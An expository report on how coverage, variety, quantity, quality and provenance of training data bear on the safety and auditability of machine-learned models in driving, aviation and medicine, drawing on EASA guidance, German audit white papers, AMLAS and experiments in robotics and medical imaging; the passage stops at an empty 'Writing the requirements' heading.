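# Data coverage, variety and quantity as requirements for safe and auditable AI models

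## What coverage, variety, quantity and quality mean

A machine-learned model is software that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. To teach a car's camera system to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post, developers collect images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the marks. Making such a model safe therefore requires setting requirements for the examples: which situations they cover, how many there are, how much they vary, how accurate they are and where they came from. The methods for setting these requirements are most developed in driving, aviation and medicine, where a wrong output can injure people.

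These terms do not yet have settled meanings, though. The same word can refer to different properties in different documents, so a data set may meet a requirement under one definition and fail it under another.

### How a model depends on its data

Most of the models in question are neural networks: layers of simple processing units, joined by connections that each carry a number, the weight. The weights and a few similar numbers are the model's parameters. Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Auditable AI Systems*, a white paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the TÜV association of technical inspection companies and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI), write that such systems often have more than 100 million parameters, far too many to set by hand. Training sets them instead. The developer supplies examples, each an input x with its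 correct answer y, and an error function L that measures how far the model's output f(x) lies from y. An algorithm then changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the average error over the n training examples:

(1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + L(f(x₂), y₂) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Developers choose some settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts, such as the step size or the number of layers. They try several values and keep the ones that score best on a second set of examples, the validation data. The best score usually overstates performance slightly, since it may partly reflect luck with those particular examples. A third set, the test data, gives a fairer estimate of performance on new cases because developers don't use it to train the model or choose its settings. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to keep the three sets separate. For safety-related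 uses, EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* prohibits any overlap between the test set and the other two.

The sum above contains only the training inputs. Two models can have the same error on every training example and give opposite answers for another input, where nobody has specified the right answer. The model's answer to that input depends on its architecture, the training algorithm and partly on chance. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the United States' scientific advisory body, states that the data are the specification of a learned component, and that this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on the assumption of smoothness, which is that the model will give an input lying between training examples an answer lying between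 theirs.

EASA formally defines a property related to this assumption, which it calls stability. If two inputs differ by less than some small δ, the outputs should differ by less than some small ε. A model can be stable around every training example and still be wrong about a kind of scene that resembles none of them. Berghoff and colleagues make the same point about formal proofs. A proof can establish robustness at one data sample, but a guarantee for the whole system would have to hold for all future inputs.

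Testing alone does not close this gap. If the test images come from the same source as the training images, they will probably lack the same conditions, and the model can score well even if it fails in those conditions.

### The operational design domain

Identifying a hole in a dataset requires knowing what the data should cover. The operational design domain (ODD) defines this as the conditions under which a system is meant to work. The term comes from automated driving, where a driver assistance system might have an ODD of freeways in daytime and good weather. Aviation has since adopted the idea, and *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sets out to characterise the ODD rigorously for aircraft and their equipment.

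EASA defines an ODD as a set of operating parameters, each with a range and a distribution. The ODD also records where the permitted range of one parameter depends on the value of another. EASA distinguishes the ODD of the learned component from the operational domain of the whole system. The component's ranges can be narrower (stricter weather limits, for example), and it may need extra parameters, such as image brightness or blur from camera vibration. These definitions are in a concept paper and are not yet binding, but EASA has made that paper the basis of its rulemaking on AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a first public consultation had opened and that a second proposal was planned for 2026.

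Some tasks allow a much more exact ODD than others. VerticalCAS is a system that advises pilots how to change their vertical motion to avoid another aircraft. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes its domain with five variables: the relative altitude, the vertical rates of the two aircraft, the time to their closest approach and the previous advice. The domain of a camera on a public road cannot be described as exactly. EASA concedes that no one can codify all the backgrounds an image might have.

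Inputs can therefore fall outside the plan in two ways, which EASA calls outliers and novelties. An outlier lies beyond the range of at least one listed parameter, such as snow when the ODD excludes it. A novelty lies within every listed range but would have counted as outside if the ODD's writers had not overlooked a parameter. For example, an ODD that specifies light, weather and road type has no parameter for electric scooters, so comparing measured values with the listed ranges will detect snow but not scooters. The National Academies use the term "open worlds" for environments like public roads, where new kinds of object appear even while the system stays inside its domain.

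### Five properties of a data set

Suppose a developer is building a pedestrian detector to work on city streets across Europe, by day and night, in dry weather, rain and snow. The developer has a million images, all taken in one city in sunshine.

Quantity is the number of examples, and a million is plenty by most standards. (Successive frames of a video show nearly the same scene, so the number of independent views may be much smaller.)

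Coverage is the extent to which the data contain the conditions, and combinations of conditions, that the model must handle. Aviation guidance calls this completeness. The million images include none taken at night, in rain or in snow. If the developer adds images from dry nights and rainy days, the data will include both night and rain but still lack rain at night.

Variety is the number of distinct people, objects, places, devices and circumstances behind the examples, including differences that nobody has listed. Suppose the camera crew goes back to the same city and films every combination of light and weather in the ODD, with the same camera and the same twenty volunteers crossing the road. The data would then cover all the listed conditions but still have poor variety, because the images show only twenty people's gaits and coats and one city's kerbs, all filmed through one lens. No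 checklist derived from the ODD would reveal this lack of variety, because the ODD does not mention details such as coats.

Representativeness means that conditions appear in the data in the same proportions as those prescribed for use or found in use. If a quarter of the driving takes place after dark but only one image in a hundred shows night, the data cover night but underrepresent it. Representative data can also fail to cover a rare condition. If one real scene in 100,000 shows a pedestrian in snow at night, a random sample of 10,000 scenes will contain no such pedestrian with probability (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90 per cent. To cover a rare condition with a data set of ordinary size, the developer has to include it more often than it occurs in use.

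Quality is the correctness of each example and its record. In a high-quality example, the label is right, the sensor captured enough detail, storage or processing has not corrupted the file, and the image's source is known. The million sunny images may be of excellent quality.

In aviation, "data quality requirements" cover more than they would elsewhere. EASA's list includes accuracy, resolution and traceability, but also completeness, representativeness and the independence of the training, validation and test sets. The meaning of "coverage" also varies. Stefani and colleagues quote a passage from EASA's guidance that asks for coverage of the whole ODD with the necessary completeness and representativeness, but their own method counts a combination of conditions as covered once it contains a single data point, however small a share of the dataset that is. A million sunny images plus one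 image for each missing combination would pass that count without being representative, as EASA's wording requires. Stefani and colleagues also warn that coverage is necessary for correct behaviour but does not guarantee it, because a test can exercise a condition without revealing the fault there.

### What each property does for performance, safety, audit and upkeep

Performance, meaning a score on some chosen measure, depends most obviously on the quantity and quality of the data. More examples usually lower the error, and wrong labels raise it. The National Academies give the example of a missing or misplaced box around an object in a training image. What the score means depends on how representative the test data are. If one pedestrian in a hundred in the test data appears at night, a detector that misses all the night-time pedestrians can still find 99 per cent of pedestrians. For this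 reason, Berghoff and colleagues write that better average performance may not be sufficient. They give the example of skin cancer detection, where a system can do much worse for black people.

Coverage and variety matter more for safety and robustness. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022), the second white paper from the same three German bodies, defines safety as protection against physical harm. Its definition of robustness includes natural variations of the input that the training data did not contain. Coverage reduces the number of such variations. Variety makes the model less likely to rely on an accidental feature of the collected data, as happened with a classifier that told bears from dogs by the snow in the background.

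Representative training data can work against safety. Training reduces the average error, which falls fastest if the model does well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. The National Academies therefore recommend designing the training data scenario by scenario, with stricter error targets where the harm would be worse, and dropping the assumption that training and test data come from one fixed distribution. EASA asks for attention to representativeness in all three data sets, but the two positions are probably closer than they look, since EASA speaks of sampling according to "the right distribution", which for training can be one that the designer prescribes. Designers have less freedom with data for other uses. Calibration, for example, adjusts a model's stated probabilities so that predictions given a probability of 0.99 are correct 99 times in a hundred, and it needs data that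 match the proportions met after release as closely as possible.

Auditability means that an outsider can check the claims. An auditor cannot work out a large network's behaviour from its weights, and formal verification does not scale to networks of that size, so much of the evidence has to come from the data and the tests. If the ODD is written down, the auditor can check coverage condition by condition. Provenance, the record of where data came from and what people did to them, makes the other properties checkable. EASA wants each data set to be unambiguously traceable to its sources and every operation on it to be reproducible. Quantity is the easiest property to audit but the least informative. Variety is the hardest to audit, although good records at least allow an auditor to count the cities, cameras and people involved.

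Maintainability is the ease of keeping a model fit for use as conditions change. When new vehicles appear or a hospital's mix of patients changes, developers must collect new examples, retrain the model and test it again. They can only tell what is new if they know what the old data contained. Berghoff and colleagues note that a larger task needs larger training and test sets, which complicate verification, and that frequent retraining adds cost. They suggest constraining the task where possible, which in this report's terms means a smaller ODD.

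### The German white papers of 2021 and 2022

The 2021 paper, which grew out of a workshop in October 2020, calls sufficient quality and quantity of training and test data paramount for performance and robustness, and therefore also for security and safety. The inference is reasonable, but it is expert judgement. It appears in a list of matters that the workshop did not treat in depth, with one reference and no measurements.

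Two arguments elsewhere in the paper offer better support. Neural networks rest on the assumption that the training data represent future data, and Berghoff and colleagues hold that this assumption fails sooner or later in all but very limited tasks. They also argue that low-quality data can do considerable harm, contrary to a belief they find common among practitioners that such data may merely be of little value. Current models extract correlations from whatever data they receive, so faults in the data can cause faults in the model's behaviour. For example, one classifier recognised pneumonia in X-rays by the word "portable" on the image.

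The 2022 paper summarises ten talks from a second workshop, held in October 2021. According to a footnote, the summaries give the speakers' opinions, not necessarily those of all the authors. One speaker argued that the quality of an AI system depends at least as much on its data as on its software. Another proposed three dimensions for the quality of validation data for automated vehicles, where "validation" means checking the vehicle's functions for approval, not tuning hyperparameters. This speaker expected the validation effort to rise disproportionately with the level of automation, from level 3, where liability shifts from the driver to the manufacturer, to level 5, full automation.

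- Volume is the amount of data, for example the kilometres driven within a variety of traffic situations and the number of cars, pedestrians and signs recorded.
- Accuracy is the correctness of the labels. It depends on the vehicle's own sensors and cameras, because the labelling starts from their output, and some ambiguity always remains at the boundaries between classes.
- Right data is the selection of the objects and labels that matter for the current traffic scene. The less relevant objects are typically the harder ones to label.

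Berghoff and colleagues report no thresholds for any of the three and no study that derives them, so the scheme is best taken as one practitioner's checklist. It is useful for labels, and its third item suggests that labelling distant or irrelevant objects may improve safety little. But it does not separately cover representativeness, the independence of test data or provenance. It also groups quantity and variety under volume, although a test fleet that drives around one sunny city for years could add many kilometres and hardly any new situations.

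## What happens to a model when its data lack variety

A model trained on data from the streets of one sunny city may work very well there but fail elsewhere. The failure can come from how training weighted the examples, which features the model learned from them, or which conditions were missing from them. These causes need different remedies. Adding data from another source is a popular one, but it sometimes makes a model worse.

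### Rare cases in an average

Training lowers the average error, so a group of cases counts only in proportion to its size. Suppose that 99 per cent of a pedestrian detector's images show ordinary scenes, where it errs 2 per cent of the time, and 1 per cent show rain at night, where it errs 40 per cent of the time. The overall error is

0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 40% = 1.98% + 0.40% = 2.38%

That is only 0.38 percentage points worse than a detector that handles wet nights as well as everything else. The same weighting affects training. Halving the error in rain at night would take 0.2 points off the total, but so would cutting the error on ordinary scenes from 2 to 1.8 per cent. The second improvement is often easier because there are 99 times as many ordinary scenes to learn from.

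The overall error rate also depends on where the detector is used. In a city where a fifth of the scenes show rain at night, the same detector would err 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 40% = 9.6% of the time. The National Academies report that this problem is common in medical imaging, when hospitals that treat mostly veterans or rural patients use a system trained at a university hospital.

Averaging over data sources can hide failures in the same way. *Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization* (2025) tested models that outline organs in medical scans, using scans from sources absent from their training data, called targets. It compared each model with one trained on the target's own scans, using the Dice score, which measures overlap with an expert's outline and has a maximum of 100. The mean gap over 16 targets was 2.8 points, but the gap for one target was 12.0.

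### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that goes with the right answer in the collected data but not in general, like the snow behind the bears or the word "portable" on the X-rays. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) produced one by giving a robot-control model further training on two tasks. In the demonstrations, camera position A always went with instruction C, and camera position B always went with instruction D. When they then gave instruction D with the camera at A, the robot carried out C, because the model had learned to choose its action by the camera position and ignore the instruction.

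The data included both camera positions and both instructions but not every combination of them, so checking each condition separately would not have revealed the gap.

Xing and colleagues also work out how strong such a link should be. Let u be something that matters to the task, such as the position of an object, and v something that does not, such as the camera's viewpoint. They measure the link by the normalised mutual information

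2 × I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

where the entropy H measures how unpredictable a factor is, and I measures how much one factor reveals about the other. The result is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Suppose two equally large data sources have no viewpoints and no object positions in common, and that viewpoint and position are independent within each source. The formula then reduces to

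4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the four entropies inside the sources, in bits. If each source has one viewpoint and one position, C is 0 and the link is perfect. If each has eight equally common viewpoints and eight equally common positions, each entropy is 3 bits, C is 12 and the link falls to 0.25.

Variety within each source therefore weakens the shortcut but does not remove it, because the viewpoint still indicates which source an example came from. Removing the shortcut requires sources that show the same positions from the same viewpoints, in similar proportions. Without similar proportions, some correlation will remain.

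Large collections can lack both variety within their component datasets and overlap between them. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot demonstrations, holds more than a million episodes from many laboratories. Xing and colleagues examined 27 of its component datasets and found that each was far less varied than ordinary image datasets and that the 27 hardly overlapped. In simulation, they then instructed three models trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three instead moved to pick up a Coke can, a task that occurs only in a different component dataset.

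### Inputs unlike any training example

Training does not determine a model's output for an input that resembles no training example. One safeguard is a novelty detector, which compares the network's internal representation of an input with its representations of known objects and flags the input if they differ.

This safeguard depends on variety too. The National Academies explain that a network learns to represent only the differences it needs for its training task. It can therefore treat a new kind of object as familiar if what makes the object new never varied in the training data. For example, a network trained to separate pedestrians from cars and lamp posts might represent a person on an electric scooter exactly as it represents a person on foot. The alarm would not go off, and the car would predict that the rider will move at walking speed. The National Academies note that developers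 currently respond by training on as much diverse data as possible, with no guarantee that the data vary in every way that matters.

### Experiments that separate variety from quantity

If these accounts are right, examples from new circumstances should help more than extra examples from old ones. This is hard to test because a new hospital usually brings more patients as well as different ones. *A Multi-Center Dataset and Benchmark for SYNTAX Segmentation of Coronary Angiograms* (2026) tested models that outline the heart's arteries by leaving one hospital at a time out of the training set and testing on it. Each omission changed both the mix of hospitals and the amount of training data (one hospital had supplied only 11 images), so the results could not show which change had affected the score.

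Training one more model separates the effects of variety and quantity. *REVELIO* (2025), which estimates mental workload from bodily signals and eye movements, compares a model trained on a single source, a model trained on all the other sources, and a model trained on a sample of those other sources cut to the size of the single one. The gap between the single-source model and the sample model measures the effect of variety, while the gap between the sample model and the full one measures the effect of quantity.

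Robotics provides much of the clearest evidence because researchers can choose where to record demonstrations and how many to make. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) recorded people pouring water and placing a computer mouse with a hand-held gripper. For one series, they used the same object in 32 environments and made 120 demonstrations in each. They trained robots on subsets with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 environments and between a thirty-second and all of the demonstrations. They then tested each robot five times in each of eight environments it had never seen.

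Scores rose with the number of environments, even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. Extra demonstrations in the same environments helped only at first. When each environment had its own object, performance levelled off at 400 demonstrations for 8 environments, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32, or about 50 per environment. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) quotes another comparison from the same study. With 16 environments, the pouring robot scored 0.74 out of 1 with one object in each and 0.73 with four objects in each, which took about four times as many demonstrations.

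Lin and colleagues then tried their recipe of 32 environments and 50 demonstrations each on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers, and the robots succeeded in about 90 per cent of trials in new places. That is impressive for an afternoon's data collection by four people, but a failure rate of one in ten is far from what a safety case would need. By their own fitted curve, a score of 0.99 for placing the mouse would take 1,191 environments, each with its own object. They fitted that curve to six points and have not tested the prediction. (A later section deals with such curves.)

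Later work has mostly confirmed that training on data from more places helps. In *π0.5*, Black and colleagues (2025) trained a household robot on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations and stopped each run after the same number of unique samples. Performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally improved with more locations. With 104, it was similar to that of a control model trained on data from the test homes. However, the 104-location model did much worse without the data from other robots and from the web, so variety of places was not enough on its own.

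Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, tested how the variety of data affects pre-training, the broad first round of training before a model learns its particular task. They drew three samples, each a tenth of a collection of over a million demonstrations. One came from a tenth of the settings, one from the tenth of the tasks most relevant to the tests, and one from every task. After identical further training, the average scores were 0.33, 0.36 and 0.46 respectively, compared with 0.28 for a model with no pre-training. Demonstrations from few settings therefore raised the score by 0.05, while the same number from every task raised it by 0.18. The sample from every task produced the highest score even though fewer of its demonstrations contained the skills under test (59 per cent, against 71 per cent in the sample of relevant tasks).

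*EgoVerse* (Punamiya and colleagues, 2026) fixed the amount of human video at 2, 4 or 8 hours and varied the number of scenes and the number of people demonstrating. Adding scenes consistently lowered the error in predicting the demonstrators' movements and was the most reliable source of improvement. The study measured prediction error rather than completed tasks, which weakens the evidence, because Lin and colleagues had found that this kind of error often fails to track how well a robot does in the real world.

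CLIP, an image classifier that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, handled unfamiliar kinds of picture unusually well. Most models trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, lost 12 percentage points of accuracy on a newly collected version of its test set, while CLIP lost 6. CLIP's developers had changed several things at once, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the possible causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

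They used a measure called effective robustness. Accuracy on unfamiliar pictures tends to rise with accuracy on familiar ones, so the measure is the amount by which a model beats what its ordinary accuracy would predict:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new set − β(accuracy on the usual set)

where β is a curve fitted to ordinary ImageNet models. To test the effect of language, the researchers recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained models on the same photographs, with captions or with labels. Captions made the models no more robust. Earlier work had already shown that randomly removing training images lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which rules out sheer size.

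Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust because its training distribution is more diverse. The evidence that the distribution matters is strong, but the conclusion that its diversity is what matters is more of an inference, since they compared different datasets without varying diversity by measured amounts.

In a more recent experiment, *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) trained the same network on one, two or three styles of image (photographs and clip art, for example) and tested it on a style it had not seen. Another version made six styles by mixing the statistics of pairs of styles. The gap between test error and training error generally narrowed as training styles were added, except on two of the test styles. But the gap can also narrow because training error rises, so this result is weaker evidence of safety than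 a fall in test error would be.

In medicine, the benefit of adding data sources depends on how different the sources are. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) used images from two to six types of slide scanner to train models to give the same answer whichever scanner was used. Agreement across scanners improved by 27 per cent with three types and levelled off at five. Adding a second, similar scanner from the same manufacturer helped little, so a list of device names can overstate how varied the data are.

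*Deep Learning-Based Diffusion MRI Tractography* (2025), on tracing nerve pathways in brain scans, compared a model trained on 20 people from six sites with one trained on 20 people from a single site. The six-site model had a Dice score of 64.5 and the one-site model 62.7, a difference smaller than the spread among the people tested. The one-site model did no worse at the other five sites than at its own. The sites may not have differed much in ways that mattered for that task.

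### Evidence from products and hospitals

Laboratory experiments can isolate the cause of a harm, and tests of commercial products can show whether it reaches people. In the best-known example, *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The systems were 88 to 94 per cent accurate overall, but they misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

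In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms. When comparing two photographs, many of them mistook different people for the same person 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. Some algorithms from Asian developers had no such gap between Asian and white faces. NIST suggested that training data might explain this, but it did not test for causes, and *Gender Shades* had no access to the companies' training data. Both studies therefore provide stronger evidence that error rates were unequal than of why they were. Their figures describe the algorithms of 2018 and 2019, not current products.

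A sepsis warning model from the medical software company Epic also performed worse at a new hospital than its developer had reported. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Epic had developed the model on data from three health systems, so having more than one source was not enough to prevent the drop. The two evaluations may have defined sepsis differently, so it is hard to say how much of the drop came from the new hospital.

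Tests on eye images found an even larger failure. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) trained networks to detect glaucoma and tested them on datasets from other sources. On one of these, G1020, the average AUC was about 0.49, no better than guessing. Training on two sources instead of one made no difference.

Other models transfer well. *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records* trained a simple statistical model on doctors' notes, diagnosis codes and medications at one Boston hospital and tested it at another, and vice versa. Performance was about the same as in single-hospital tests in one direction and significantly lower in the other, although the researchers still judged the transfer good. Drug names and diagnosis codes probably contain less information about which hospital they came from than images do about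 which machine made them.

Nobody knows how common these failures are, because most researchers don't test for them. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 40 of 213 studies tested their model on a separate dataset. Most of those 40 used another public benchmark, sometimes a later edition of the one they had trained on, and few tested at independent hospitals.

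### When another source makes a model worse

When a model fails at a new hospital, the natural response is to add that hospital's data to the training set. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether this helps, using about 650,000 chest X-rays from four public collections and treating each collection as one hospital. For nine diagnostic labels, they trained one network on a single hospital's X-rays and another on those plus a second hospital's, then tested both networks on both hospitals.

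The researchers divided the test cases into four groups, patients with and without the disease at each hospital, and reported the lowest of the four accuracies. In 47 of 108 comparisons (43 per cent), the network with more data did worse on this measure, even though the added X-rays came from one of the hospitals in the test. When the researchers cut the combined set to the size of the original, the share rose to 51 per cent, so some of the benefit of adding the second hospital had come from quantity alone.

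The proposed explanation is a shortcut created by combining the data. Pneumonia appears in 6.8 per cent of the X-rays in one collection and 1.3 per cent in another, so knowing the hospital helps to predict the disease in the combined set, even though it doesn't help to identify which patients within a hospital are ill. The network can identify the hospital easily. A network could tell one pair of hospitals from the other pair with 99.6 per cent accuracy using a patch of 8 × 8 pixels from the centre of an X-ray.

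If the network uses this shortcut, its accuracy should rise for patients whose hospital is a correct clue to their diagnosis and fall for the rest. This happened in 37 of the 47 cases. A simpler cause may also contribute. Adding many healthy patients makes a network less likely to predict disease, which lowers its accuracy on ill patients when the cut-off is fixed. The networks were also weak to begin with. For pneumonia, the median accuracy in the worst group was only 16 per cent, and the size of the effect might be different in a model good enough to use.

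An earlier chest X-ray study, which Compton and colleagues discuss, had found that training on two sources raised average accuracy. This does not contradict their finding, because average accuracy can rise while accuracy on the worst group falls, as in the calculation about rain at night.

One remedy is to drop healthy patients from one hospital's training data until the disease is equally common in both hospitals' data. This improved the two-hospital network in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital had hurt performance, but the balanced network beat the one trained on a single hospital in only 33. Where adding the second hospital had helped, balancing reduced performance in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it discarded data. Balancing is therefore worth trying, but developers also need to compare the result with the single-hospital network.

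Glaucoma detection gave a milder version of the same result. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, networks trained on two sources beat those trained on the worse source alone by 0.034 in AUC, but did not beat those trained on the better one. Developers cannot know which source is better for a new clinic without labelled images from that clinic, so pooling still protects them against choosing the worse one. On one dataset, however, pooling raised the share of glaucoma cases detected from 80 to 92 per cent while also raising the share of healthy eyes flagged from 58 to 75 per cent.

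Extra variety can also do harm by making the examples inconsistent, even when the model learns no shortcut. Shi and colleagues point out that people demonstrate the same movement at different speeds, so the data contain several conflicting answers for the same scene. Evening out the speeds while keeping people's different routes raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, as much as using 2.5 times the pre-training data had. Amirian and colleagues cite an older experiment in which a robot trained on 300 demonstrations from six operators of mixed skill performed worse than one trained on 200 from a single experienced operator.

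Irrelevant examples can hurt too. Long and colleagues (2026), in *Ego Guidance*, added first-person video to a robot's training data. The robot performed worse with the raw video than with none, but slightly better than with none when they kept only steady clips with visible hands, about a quarter of the hours.

The same researchers provide the clearest recent evidence against variety as a goal in itself. They kept the dataset at 200,000 clips and increased the variety of scenes, objects or interactions, but none of these changes gave a consistent gain. The set with the most varied objects did worse. More hours of video kept helping over the range they tried. They call the comparison preliminary, and video of people differs from the robot's own demonstrations, so it does not overturn the results for environments. But it suggests that a model may need enough examples of each thing before adding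 more kinds helps.

### Which variety to ask for

A requirement that data be "diverse" means little unless it defines the term. In *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*, Zhao and colleagues (2024) examined 135 image and text datasets and argued that creators need to define diversity and check that they have achieved it. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) notes that the term has at least five meanings in that work, including variety in the content, in the people represented and in the annotators' backgrounds. It is often unclear which meaning a paper is using.

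Counting the devices used to record a dataset can overstate its variety. The video collection that Amirian and colleagues describe was recorded on 56 phone models, but some were used far more than others. Measured by how evenly the hours are spread across them, the collection has the variety of about 16 equally used phone models. Amirian and colleagues work for the company that built the collection, and to their credit they published the smaller number.

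The experiments suggest that variety helps most when it changes something that should not affect the answer, such as the room, the scanner or the weather, without changing how likely each answer is. It helps least when the new source is nearly the same as the old one. It becomes dangerous when the source predicts the answer, or when different sources give different answers to the same input.

Suppose the developer of the pedestrian detector buys night images from a supplier who filmed only at busy crossings. Nearly every night image now contains a pedestrian, while many of the daytime images show empty roads. The data now include night, but the detector can learn that darkness, or the grain of the supplier's camera, means a pedestrian. The car might then brake on an empty road at night. Night images without pedestrians, and some daytime images from the supplier's camera, would help the developer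 more than another thousand images of busy crossings.

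## Deciding what the data must cover

The supplier who filmed only busy crossings may have delivered exactly what the developer ordered, since an order for "night images of pedestrians" does not include empty streets. A better order would have required empty streets too and explained that a car that brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there can cause a rear-end collision. A data requirement is a checkable statement traced to a use or a hazard.

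AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, includes a procedure for writing and justifying such statements. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages: defining the scope, setting requirements for the model, managing the data, training, verification and deployment. The first three stages produce the data requirements. AMLAS takes the results of a hazard analysis as its starting point, so the whole procedure has seven steps:

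1. State what the system is for and who or what will act on its output.
2. Analyse the hazards, including how the model's errors could contribute to them.
3. Describe the operational design domain (ODD).
4. List the factors that could change the input or the model's error.
5. Set the values and limits of each factor.
6. Write the data requirements and trace each one to a hazard.
7. Review them after the first tests.

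### Intended use and hazards

A model's intended use includes what happens to its output. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a cancer screening system, whose safety requirements depend on whether an independent clinician checks the results. The intended use also determines which people the data should describe. Hospitals admit COVID-19 patients to intensive care by different criteria, which change with the number of free beds. A model that predicts deaths among these patients will therefore be used on sicker people in one hospital than in another.

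The hazard analysis identifies possible harms and the errors that could lead to them. According to the National Academies, engineers usually first estimate how likely and how serious each hazard is, then choose safeguards, and then write the safety requirements.

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, worked with the engineering company Bosch on an example in which a self-driving car must stop at a crossing if someone is using it. They derived three requirements for the component that detects pedestrians. When the car is 50 metres away, the component must identify anyone on the crossing or within a metre of it. It may miss a person in no more than one video frame in five, because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. It must also place each person within 50 centimetres of their true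 position.

Other people can check the reasoning because it is written down. Gauerhof and colleagues chose 50 metres as the distance a car needs to stop comfortably from 60 km/h if it loses about 20 km/h each second. That car would stop in three seconds at an average speed of 30 km/h, so it would travel only 25 metres. It would cover 50 metres in that time if it didn't slow down, so the figure may be a slip, or it may include an unstated allowance for reaction time. Any error would also affect the data, because the same distance determines how far away the pedestrians in the images should be.

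False alarms can also be hazardous. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates AMLAS with a stop sign detector. The detector must find any sign within 80 metres in 95 per cent of frames and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. It must also report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames. With a camera that takes 30 frames a second, a 1 per cent rate would produce a false sign about every three seconds. The limit is only safe if a later component waits for several frames to agree before the car brakes, so nobody can set it by looking at the model alone.

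### Conditions, factors and values

The ODD in the crossing example covers UK roads in daylight and in variable weather. Excluding a condition makes the model's task easier, but developers may still need data on it. The car has to detect when it is leaving its ODD, and the National Academies point out that a detector for this will make errors if it relies on machine learning. A car that must hand over control in fog therefore needs images of fog, even if its pedestrian detector never has to work in fog.

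To list the factors the data must cover, Hawkins and colleagues suggest looking at differences within the domain (such as patients' ethnicity), outside influences such as weather, and known ways the technology fails. Gauerhof and colleagues used known failures to require images that show the effects of wear, such as a scratched lens. They also listed distance and occlusion (something hiding part of the pedestrian), which a description of roads and weather could easily omit.

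Each factor then needs values with clear limits. In the stop-sign example, rain and fog each have four levels: none, low, medium and high. Two people could label the same weather differently unless each level is defined by a measurement, such as millimetres of rain per hour or metres of visibility.

Even a plain word like "snow" can mislead readers about what a dataset covers. Gauerhof and colleagues trained an experimental pedestrian detector on JAAD, a public dataset of street videos that includes snow on the ground but no falling snow. The detector's miss rate for small, unobstructed pedestrians, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates, was 39 per cent in the snow images and 47 per cent overall. The detector did relatively well in the snow images, but this provides no evidence about how it would perform in a snowstorm.

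The pedestrian detector for European city streets can serve as an example here and in later sections. Suppose its developer settles on five factors:

| Factor | Values | Rule for deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting (4) | Daylight; dusk or dawn; lit street at night; unlit street at night | Dusk and dawn last while the sun is 0 to 6 degrees below the horizon |
| Weather (5) | Dry; light rain; heavy rain; falling snow; lying snow only | Heavy rain starts at 4 mm an hour |
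| Posture (4) | Standing; walking; running; crouching or seated | Wheelchair users count as seated |
| Occlusion (3) | Under 25% hidden; 25–75% hidden; over 75% hidden | Share of the person's outline behind something else |
| Clothing (3) | Dark; light or bright; outline hidden | An umbrella or rain cape counts as a hidden outline, whatever its colour |

These values are illustrative, and a real team would have to justify each of them. The two values for snow avoid the ambiguity in JAAD. Fog is missing because this ODD excludes it. The five factors allow 4 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 720 combinations, and every added factor multiplies that number, so the list leaves out many things that matter, such as the city, the camera and headlight glare. The developer can still write separate requirements for them.

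### Writing the requirements

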